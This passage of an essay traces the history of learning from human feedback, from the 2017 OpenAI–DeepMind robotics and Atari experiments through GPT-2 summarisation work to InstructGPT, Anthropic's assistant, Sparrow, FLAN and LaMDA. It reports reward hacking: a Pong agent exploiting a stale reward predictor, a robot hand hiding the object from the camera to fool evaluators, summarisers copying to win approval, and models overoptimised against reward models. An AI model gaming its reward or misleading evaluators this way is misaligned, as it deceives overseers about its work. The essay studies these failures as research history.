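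On the robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. With 1,400 choices from the program, the agents did slightly better than with the real reward, perhaps because the predictor learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward soon afterwards. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, so this advantage came partly from the instructions and not only from what untrained people know.

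The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent outscored one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on the program's choices improved a good deal but never matched those trained on the real score. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

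The backflip mattered more than any of these scores, because no reward function for it existed. The one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the result was "a lot less elegant". The team also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg and an Enduro car to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

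The authors supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours, so these results don't show that outsiders could have taught them. The benchmark results with human feedback are also limited, because each came from a single run, while those with the program's choices are averages of three or five runs.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment needed about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. They concluded that there was little left to gain from using less feedback. Costs this low could have encouraged a company to pursue the method.

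### Agents that fooled the predictor or the person

In one test, the program that picked clips by their real reward replaced the human judges. The researchers collected all its feedback at the start and then left the agent to train. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The predictor had been trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. As the agent changed, it reached situations not covered by the feedback, where the predictor could badly overestimate the reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue during training. Leike and colleagues classed the episode as reward hacking, the same fault as in the vacuum cleaner example.

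In another failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the human evaluators as if it were holding it. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help them judge depth.

Christiano had warned in 2015 that systems might find unintended ways to win approval, and within two years a very simple one did. The robot need not have meant to deceive anyone, because the training rewarded whatever looked right to the person, and a hand in front of the camera looked right. A skeptic may fairly point out that the repair was ordinary engineering and that it worked. It worked because somebody noticed the problem, which is easy with a robot hand and an object on a screen.

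### The motive the two companies gave

Both companies presented the work as safety research when they announced it. OpenAI described removing the need for people to write goal functions as a step "towards building safe AI systems", because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. It said its announcement post was representative of its safety team's work, named DeepMind's safety team as its partner, and said they would keep collaborating on long-term AI safety. At DeepMind, Leike and colleagues gave the same reason and said that how people tell a system what they want is one of the central questions in technical AI safety. Journalists repeated the message, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

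The paper gives both safety and practical usefulness as reasons for the work. Its introduction cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the gap between human values and the objectives of machines, and calls communicating our real objectives to agents a significant step towards closing it. The abstract opens with systems that "interact usefully with real-world environments", and the conclusion discusses future practical applications. A company also has reasons to advertise its concern for safety, so the announcements alone would not establish that safety was a motive. Christiano's published proposal from 2015 is better evidence, because he argued for training on human approval on safety grounds before he had an OpenAI product or announcement to promote.

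### Who supplied which part

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson's, and that their preference formula is Bradley and Terry's. They also noted that TAMER learns a reward function, though in much simpler settings. Academic researchers had therefore published the basic cycle of RLHF before safety researchers took it up. Its developers wanted more efficient training, less hand-tuning and machines that ordinary users could teach.

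General reinforcement-learning engineering provided most of the tools for the experiment. The team used two existing algorithms, trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. (PPO, the algorithm later used for InstructGPT, does not appear in the paper.) Other researchers had built these algorithms to get high scores on tasks with a known reward, and had also built the physics simulator, the Atari test suite and the network design for the game-playing agents. The team reports changing only one of the usual settings, the one that controls how much the robots explore. Without this earlier work, the team would have had no capable learner to train, even with a good model of human preferences.

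The safety-motivated team described its key contribution as "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". This took more than plugging one part into another:

- It replaced the short list of features with a deep network that learned from the robot's state or the pixels on the screen.
- It showed people short clips where Akrour had shown whole attempts. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as he had, for less than ten times as much human time.
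- It compared clips that began in different situations, which Wirth and colleagues were still listing as an unsolved problem at the end of 2017.
- It tested what happens when feedback stops early, and published the resulting failure.

In a useful outside assessment, Wirth and colleagues, who included Akrour, wrote that the deep-network method greatly improved scalability and allowed more expressive reward functions, but required many preferences. So alignment researchers cannot claim credit for the idea behind RLHF, but they have a good claim to the first version that worked with deep networks on hard tasks.

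Other researchers were also moving toward combining human feedback with deep learning. The survey recommended that the field borrow from recent successes in deep reinforcement learning, although its final revision came after the 2017 paper and may reflect it. In September 2017, three months after that paper, *Deep TAMER* extended Knox and Stone's method to agents that face much more complex inputs. It cites Christiano and colleagues, so it is not fully independent, but three months is a short time to conceive and finish such a project. The safety researchers may therefore have been only months ahead in combining human feedback with deep learning. Their lead in using comparisons, the version later applied to language models, is harder to estimate because *Deep TAMER* grew out of a method in which people score actions one at a time.

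## Human feedback moves to language models, 2017–2020

Christiano hoped to repeat the 2017 experiment with a language model by mid-2018. He saw training on human comparisons as a first step towards having AI systems help people judge other systems' work, and language was the natural medium for that. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later first author on OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 papers, helped him build a prototype on an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, an older design for processing text. The results were too weak to justify a larger version.

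Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was even more convinced that language was the right place to study the problem. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own software while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The team published its first results in September 2019, more than a year later than Christiano had planned.

### Five thousand choices and a better storyteller

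In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Their practical reason for the work was that training on example texts does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own text. Their safety reason was that the more ambitious oversight schemes need people and machines to communicate in language.

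In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive, happy way or with vivid physical description. Labellers hired through Scale AI read the passage and picked the best of four continuations. An earlier version had asked them for scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model improved.

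Labellers preferred the model trained on about 5,000 human choices to the same model without feedback for 88% of passages in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. The researchers also trained a model on scores from a program that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The model trained on human choices beat this one in 77% of cases, so on this task human judgement added something that the automatic measure did not.

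### The penalty for drifting

When Ziegler and colleagues let the model chase the reward model's score without restraint, it continued one passage with words that included "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Their safeguard was a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β × log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the passage, *y* is a continuation and r is the reward model's score. The original model would write *y* with probability ρ(*y* | *x*), and the model in training writes it with probability π(*y* | *x*). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a continuation ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty lowers the score by about 2.3β. The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities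 has moved from another. Many researchers therefore call the penalty the KL term.

An invented example shows what β does. Suppose the original model has only three ways to continue a passage. The reward model has never seen gibberish and mistakenly gives it the highest score. The last three columns show the probabilities that earn the most reward after the penalty:

| Continuation | Score | Original model | β = 2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
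|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull and sensible | 0 | 90% | 84.5% | 23.8% | under 0.01% |
| Cheerful and sensible | 1 | 9.99% | 15.5% | 74.1% | 4.3% |
| Cheerful gibberish | 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2.1% | 95.7% |

These figures come from multiplying each original probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The model learns almost nothing with β at 2, mostly does what people wanted at 0.3, and learns to write gibberish at 0.1.

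The column for 0.3 also shows why training settles there. The gibberish has become about 208 times as likely as before, so its penalty is 0.3 × log 208, or 1.6, which leaves 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The cheerful, sensible text is about 7.4 times as likely, so its penalty is 0.6, which leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The dull text has become less likely, so it gets a bonus of 0.4 on top of its score of 0. Since all three are now worth the same, the model gains nothing by shifting further.

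The penalty also stops the model from writing the same thing every time. In the two style tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had no part in OpenAI's safety programme.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarize Reddit posts whose authors had added a short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers collected up to 60,000 labels for each task and, as in the 2017 experiment, kept collecting them while the model trained.

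Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to those from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They even preferred them to summaries written by people, on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These results rightly worried Ziegler and colleagues, because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A simple program that copied the first three sentences beat the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

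Copying made summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of two datasets and judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. The supervised model often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, but this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to a person's summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Labellers agreed with the researchers on the best of four texts only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

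This resembles the 2017 case in which a robot hand hid the object from the camera, except that here the shortcut began with the judges. A company that looked only at its approval figures would have concluded that its summaries were better than human ones.

Another failure came from a coding mistake that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing fluent text while being trained towards what people would rate lowest. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller halt the process.

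### Better labels and a larger model

Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al.), came out in September 2020. The team kept the reward model, PPO and the drift penalty, but used larger models of the GPT-3 type, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. It made a bigger change in how it treated the people who gave the feedback.

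The researchers stopped collecting labels live and sent comparisons out in large batches, which left time to check quality. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. They paid labellers by the hour, trained them, answered questions in a shared chat room, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and dismissed those who did worst. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they took a summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These were choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

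The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, more than half of which were about relationships. People preferred summaries from the smaller model trained with this feedback to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had not been trained on any.

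The reward model had learned more than a shortcut this time. When the researchers reversed who did what to whom in a summary, the reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It was still biased toward longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

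Stiennon and colleagues then measured what happens when a model trains too hard against such a judge. They trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties, and asked people to rate the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while their predicted scores kept rising, and eventually people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest. This is a clear case of the breakdown that Bengio had predicted in 2019 for models optimised against a fixed learned judge. The problem also occurs without human feedback. Optimising for ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, went wrong sooner and never reached the same quality.

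The 2020 experiment leaves open how much of the gain was due to the reinforcement learning and how much to the care taken over the data, which matters a good deal for assigning credit. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users quickly wrote for their own posts, while the RLHF models also drew on thousands of hours of careful labelling. A fair test would have spent the same effort on well-written example summaries and trained a supervised model on those. The team could not afford this, so the result shows only that RLHF on good judgements beats imitation of mediocre examples.

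Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their work was "motivated in part by longer-term concerns" about AI systems that are misaligned with what people want. They said that a false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous. They also wanted to extend the method to tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, perhaps by training other models to help people judge it. A team that only wanted a better summariser would have had less reason to pursue this.

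### Similar work without a safety agenda

Other researchers were working on the same problem for more everyday reasons. They already used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation programs, but the rewards were automatic scores widely known to be poor. Human ratings were an obvious alternative. In July 2017, a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber published *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, in which they trained a translation system on simulated ratings made by adding human-like errors to automatic scores.

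In April 2018 Julia Kreutzer, a computational linguist at Heidelberg, and her colleagues reported an attempt to use shoppers' ratings to improve the translation of product titles for online shopping, in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* Shoppers had left about 148,000 star ratings on some 70,000 titles. Training on these ratings failed, although the same techniques worked with simulated ratings, and the researchers blamed unreliable judgements. They had more success with signals taken from users' searches.

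Their next step, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, May 2018), came close to RLHF. They asked university students to judge 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks, trained a model to predict the judgements, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1. This gain was modest compared with the 7 or so points that training on proper reference translations could have added, but it came from feedback on only 800 translations.

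Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg also found that five-point ratings worked better than comparisons, once they had corrected for harsh and lenient raters. OpenAI's researchers reached the opposite view. The Heidelberg group recognised that a system might produce text that the reward model could not judge, so they kept the system's choices conservative. They used no drift penalty and no general-purpose language model. Their work drew on safety research, taking its method for learning from comparisons from Christiano's 2017 paper. They saw great potential at larger scale, but OpenAI ran the far larger experiments that followed in 2019 and 2020.

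The drift penalty has a different history. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, July 2019) described chatbots that learn from how people respond to them. The MIT team put more than 40 dialogue models online, let people talk to them for several months, then trained new models on the stored conversations. Training penalized the new models for departing from a model pretrained on ordinary dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the same idea two months later. Jaques and others had used an earlier form of the penalty in 2017 for models that compose music.

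In another respect this work was further from RLHF than the translation experiments, because it did not train a model on explicit human judgements. Jaques and colleagues thought that asking people to press buttons or fill in reports "does not scale", so they wrote formulas that inferred approval from the conversation itself, using signs such as how cheerful the person sounded, how much they typed and how long they stayed. If this version had become the standard, chatbots might have been trained to keep people talking, which is close to the objective that Facebook had to abandon for its news feed. So a route to chatbots that learn from people existed without the safety researchers, but it might have led to a worse method.

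The MIT work continued in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A survey, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), presented the 2019 chatbot as an example of learning from a fixed set of past data, a line of research with its own problems and literature.

Researchers in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel came closest of all with *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), published that September, slightly before the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. They started from the finding that people did not consider more than half of the summaries ROUGE rated as good to be good. They took 2,500 existing summaries that crowd workers had rated, turned the ratings into comparisons, and trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train two summarisers to score well on that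 model.

Five people rated the better of these at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The test covered only 30 articles, but the difference was statistically significant. Böhm and colleagues wanted summaries that people would like, and wrote nothing about AI risk. They did not cite the 2017 experiment, but they did cite Kreutzer's translation study, which had drawn on that experiment. The German Research Foundation helped pay for the work by Böhm and colleagues.

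Böhm and colleagues still lacked some of what OpenAI had. Their reinforcement learning only taught a small system which sentences to select, and a separate program did any rewording. They used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to read the texts, but did not train it further because they had too little data and the training needed too much computing. OpenAI's larger summariser took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) for the reinforcement learning alone. Böhm and colleagues suggested also using learned rewards for translation and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues, who named the Böhm paper as one of two that they followed, took up the approach on a large scale.

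Companies were also collecting feedback on chatbots, but tended to use simpler training methods. Ziegler and colleagues mention two examples from 2019. Yi and colleagues, several of them at Amazon, learned rewards from people's judgements of conversations and adapted those rewards for use in supervised learning. Hancock and colleagues, working with Facebook, had a chatbot ask people what it should have said and trained it to imitate their answers. Both examples fit the guess that a commercial laboratory would have tried supervised learning first.

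| Work | Date | Human feedback | Learned reward model | Reinforcement learning on a large pretrained language model | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | May 2018 | Ratings and comparisons of 800 translations | Yes | No | No |
| Jaques and colleagues | July 2019 | Signals in stored conversations | No | No | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Yes | No | No |
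| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | Up to 60,000 choices per task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By September 2019, people with no special concern about AI risk had published a learned reward for text and a drift penalty, and had trained working systems with each. This is the best evidence from the period for the view that RLHF was replaceable. OpenAI's team was hardly ahead of them in ideas. It led in combining the parts on a large general-purpose model and in paying for tens of thousands of careful judgements. A university group would have struggled to afford either, but a large company could have afforded both, and the delay would have depended on when one saw a reason to do so.

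### Why the safety team wanted larger models

This estimate assumes that large language models would have arrived on the same schedule without the safety researchers. Some of those researchers doubt it.

Dario Amodei's website describes him as the leader of the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and a co-inventor of RLHF. He now runs the AI company Anthropic, and in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* he says that its seven founders had all thought about AI safety for years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he regards GPT-2 and GPT-3 as originally a by-product of safety research, because RLHF did not work on models as small as the first GPT and the team had to build bigger ones to test and refine it. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, has said that the safety team also worked on scaling because it wanted to forecast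 where AI was going and thought that good forecasts would make others take its concerns seriously.

These recollections come from people who now run a company that sells large language models, and they have an interest in tracing those models back to safety research. The author lists give the recollections some independent support. Three of the GPT-2 paper's six authors also co-wrote the 2019 paper on human preferences. Five of that paper's eight authors, including Amodei, appear on the GPT-3 paper. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, had also worked on the 2017 experiment. The failed LSTM prototype is also consistent with Amodei's account.

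But shared authorship doesn't establish why OpenAI paid for the models. Radford's work on language began before the safety team had any use for it, and a model that performs many tasks with no extra training is attractive to any AI company. By 2019, other laboratories were also building larger language models, including Google with T5. Safety may have led certain people to join the work and push it forward without being the reason it happened.

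Christiano considers safety researchers' involvement in training language models more consequential than RLHF itself. In 2023 he wrote that the more serious argument that they had done harm rested on this involvement. He guessed "wildly" that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Amodei, who was much more involved in scaling, presumably had a larger effect.

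If Amodei's account is even partly right, it complicates both sides' claims about credit. Skeptics could not treat GPT-3 as a product of ordinary AI development that safety researchers later corrected. Those who credit safety researchers with the correction would also have to hold them partly responsible for how early the problem arrived.

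## From research result to product, 2021–2022

After the 2020 summarisation paper, some members of Christiano's team began applying its method to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, and the group doing it became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the alignment team. Lowe and Leike then led the InstructGPT project together.

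### Training on what customers asked for

The summarisation models had one task, but OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 for almost anything. Ouyang and colleagues needed example instructions but had few, because GPT-3's users rarely phrased their prompts as instructions. They therefore asked their labellers to write the first ones, basing some on uses that people had described when applying for access. The team trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and put it on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers typed real instructions into it, and a notice told them that OpenAI might train on these. About 46% of the requests in the reward model's dataset asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 8% were chat.

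Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each request. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking was an efficient way to collect them. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model fitted its training data too closely and judged new replies poorly. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one request at once, an ordinary machine-learning fix that any company's engineers could have supplied.

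Labellers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt containing examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

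Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning added 4.9 and reinforcement learning added 60, in line with OpenAI's claim that the two stages used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

### What the training cost in ability, and what it left unfixed

Training on human preferences made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The team took it seriously because a high tax would tempt developers to leave capable models unaligned. Strengthening the drift penalty did not solve the problem, since it lowered the reward a good deal and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests. The team instead added a term to the quantity that training tries to maximise:

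average of { r(*x*, *y*) − β × log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)] } + γ × average of log π(*z*)

The part in braces is the reward model's score minus the drift penalty, as in the 2019 experiment, but the starting point ρ is now the supervised model. In the new term, *z* is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. If the model assigns such passages half the probability it did before, log π(*z*) falls by about 0.69 and the total falls by 0.69γ. The term therefore penalizes the model for forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Adding it repaired much of the damage and lifted the model above GPT-3 on one test of common sense, though the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests.

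InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarising, where all the information should come from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages when prompted to be respectful, but it had no advantage without that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

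InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this excessive hedging by telling labellers to reward humility. They thought a more serious limitation was that the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

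The most interesting claim for alignment research in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" was that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general. The model could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about computer code, although such requests made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. This generalization matters for more capable systems because people can't supervise a model on every task it will perform. However, the evidence was thin, since the team picked examples to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

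### Anthropic's assistant

Several of OpenAI's former safety researchers, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were now at Anthropic. The company's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), gave safety as the reason for the work and warned that problems of control could have "truly devastating results" in more powerful systems. It defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. It argued for studying chatbots because general and fairly capable models now existed, so alignment researchers no longer had an excuse for working only on specialised systems or theory.

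Askell and colleagues began with the simplest method they could think of. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before the user's input. Because a language model continues the text it receives, it kept responding as the assistant. The assistant never refused a request in these conversations, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. A developer could therefore get part of the way to a usable assistant without human feedback.

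The researchers also compared training models to imitate good examples with training them on preferences. On tasks where answers vary in quality by degree, such as summarization, models trained on preferences identified the better answer much more accurately than models trained by imitation, and the gap often grew with model size. On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, preferences added little. These results gave Anthropic a reason to go beyond imitation, although recognizing a better answer is a different skill from writing one.

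Anthropic then applied RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train it to do the opposite. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. For about five weeks it also retrained its models roughly weekly on new comparisons, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant.

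Bai and colleagues found an alignment tax only in small models. After RLHF, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with them, which they called an "alignment bonus". This suggests that RLHF mainly made existing knowledge easier to reach, since the bonus disappeared once examples had shown the model what to do. RLHF also improved models that already specialised in programming. The researchers concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". If so, companies needed little persuasion from people worried about catastrophe to adopt RLHF.

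These results show that the tax depends on the size of the model. A team that had studied only small models would have concluded that safety and ability conflict, which supports the safety researchers' argument for working with large ones. The results don't refute OpenAI's finding of a tax, because the two companies used different models and mostly different tests.

A model that Anthropic trained only to be helpful scored higher on helpfulness than one also trained to be harmless, but it was far easier to misuse. The team thought its data partly explained the lower helpfulness of the harmless model, because workers had rarely shown the model how to respond well to a harmful request. OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to be harmless, so Anthropic took the method further in this respect.

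Bai and colleagues reported several weaknesses. Crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The finished assistant insisted that five is greater than seven. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers warned that the writers had asked easy questions. They also worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface".

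### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind's version was Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues presented in September 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Geoffrey Irving, by then at DeepMind, was the last author. The researchers thought words such as "harmful" were too vague for raters, so they wrote 23 short rules, such as not threatening anyone or claiming to have feelings. Raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time and then judged whether it had. One reward model was trained on those judgements, and others were trained on which replies people preferred.

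Sparrow could also search Google and show raters the passage behind its answer. Raters judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with the comparison models. People also preferred it to versions that used only supervised fine-tuning. But the training could make some biases worse, and DeepMind's researchers thought their rules needed to be expanded substantially before anyone used them in the real world. They hoped later to have AI systems argue for and against an answer to help people judge it, so they also saw Sparrow as a step towards overseeing more capable systems.

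### Google's supervised route

Researchers at Google got models to follow instructions without any preference data. In September 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). For instance, a collection of film reviews marked positive or negative can become a series of requests to say whether the reviewer liked the film. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model to give the recorded answers and called the result FLAN. On types of task that it had not been trained on, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

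FLAN came out half a year before the InstructGPT paper and aimed to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. It is good evidence that ordinary research would have produced models that follow instructions, though only instructions of a narrow kind. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the FLAN data, labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explained that researchers build such datasets around tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, and that these two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

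OpenAI ran that comparison itself, on requests to its own product, so some advantage for its models was inevitable. Its supervised model, trained on the labellers' demonstrations, also beat the FLAN version, by roughly 70% to 30%. Much of the difference therefore came from good examples of what customers wanted, before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73% of the time, so the later stages also helped.

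*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was closer to a finished chatbot. Google trained the model, which also had 137 billion parameters, on public conversations and other web text. Crowdworkers then rated its replies on whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, and whether they met safety objectives derived from Google's published AI principles. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings for its own replies. For each turn, it generated several candidates, rejected those it predicted people would call unsafe, and returned the one with the highest predicted quality.

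Such a system can only choose among replies that the model already tends to write, whereas RLHF changes what the model tends to write. LaMDA also learned to look things up by imitating crowdworkers who researched factual claims with a search tool. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in quality between LaMDA's replies and crowdworkers' own, but LaMDA remained below human level in safety and in reliance on sources.

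The two camps are harder to tell apart here than the method suggests. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their safety work could be seen, at a high level, as "AI value alignment", and they tried to reward interesting replies without rewarding the model for keeping people talking. But they were concerned with offensive, biased or dangerous replies to users, which an ordinary product team at a large company had enough reason to care about.

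### What each route had achieved by late 2022

| System | Human input | Training after pretraining | What it achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 2021 | Over 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions | Supervised | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without examples | Poor fit to open-ended requests |
| LaMDA, January 2022 | Ratings of conversations; examples of research | Supervised, with filtering and ranking of replies | Conversation closer to human quality | Safety and use of sources below human level |
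| InstructGPT, March 2022 | Demonstrations and rankings | Supervised, then RLHF | Labellers preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time | Followed harmful instructions |
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Choices between two replies | RLHF, starting from a model trained to act as if prompted | More helpful and less harmful, with no loss of ability at large sizes | Errors too subtle for raters |
| Sparrow, September 2022 | Preferences and judgements of single rules | RLHF, with ranking of replies | Broke rules in 8% of attempts to make it do so | Some biases grew |

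Nobody had given all five systems the same test, so the table can't be used to rank them. Supervised training had produced one model that was good at well-defined tasks and another that was good at conversation. RLHF had produced general assistants that could write, explain and converse, and the developers who used it had compared it with supervised training on their own models and found that RLHF worked better.

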